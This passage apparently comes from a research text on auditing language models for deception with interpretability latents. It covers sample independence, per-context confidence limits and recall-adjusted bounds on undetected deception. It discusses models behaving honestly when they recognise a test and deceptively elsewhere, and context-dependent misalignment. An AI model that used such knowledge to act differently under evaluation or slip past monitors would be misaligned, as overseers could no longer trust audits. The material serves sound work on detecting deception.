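The contexts must be independent. Three hundred false statements in one long role-play are closer to one context than to 300, because whatever causes the latent to miss one will probably affect the others too. The contexts must also be a random sample of those that matter. If an auditor writes 300 prompts from a single template, the 1% limit applies only to prompts from that template.

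An average limit can also hide a complete failure in a rare context. If role-play makes up 1% of the contexts and the group misses every falsehood there, a random sample of 100 contexts has a 37% chance of including no role-play at all. Sampling each kind of context separately is safer. If there are five kinds and the auditor finds no misses in 60 samples of each, every kind has its own limit of about 5%. To have 95% confidence in all five limits at once, the auditor needs about 90 samples of each.

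Certifying absence is harder, because the auditor has no known cases of deception to count. Suppose the auditor runs the group on 3,000 independent conversations, reviews every alarm and finds no deception. The rate of deception that the group can detect is then below about 0.1%. If its recall is $r$, the limit on all deception is

$$\frac{3}{n\,r}$$

This limit is still about 0.1% at a recall of 96%, but it rises to 1% at the 10% recall that the main latent had in role-play. If the auditor doesn't know the recall in some context, they can't set a useful limit from the absence of alarms there. The recall figure also comes from examples that someone wrote or provoked, and real deception may activate different latents.

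The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model doesn't always put into words. If a model is honest in tests and deceptive elsewhere, more test conversations will lower the auditor's limit without making it more relevant to real use. Samples from real use would help, if the auditor can obtain them and protect users' privacy.

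Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. It argues that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. An audit with a dictionary should make the same distinction by giving a separate limit for each kind of context tested and no limit for contexts that nobody sampled.
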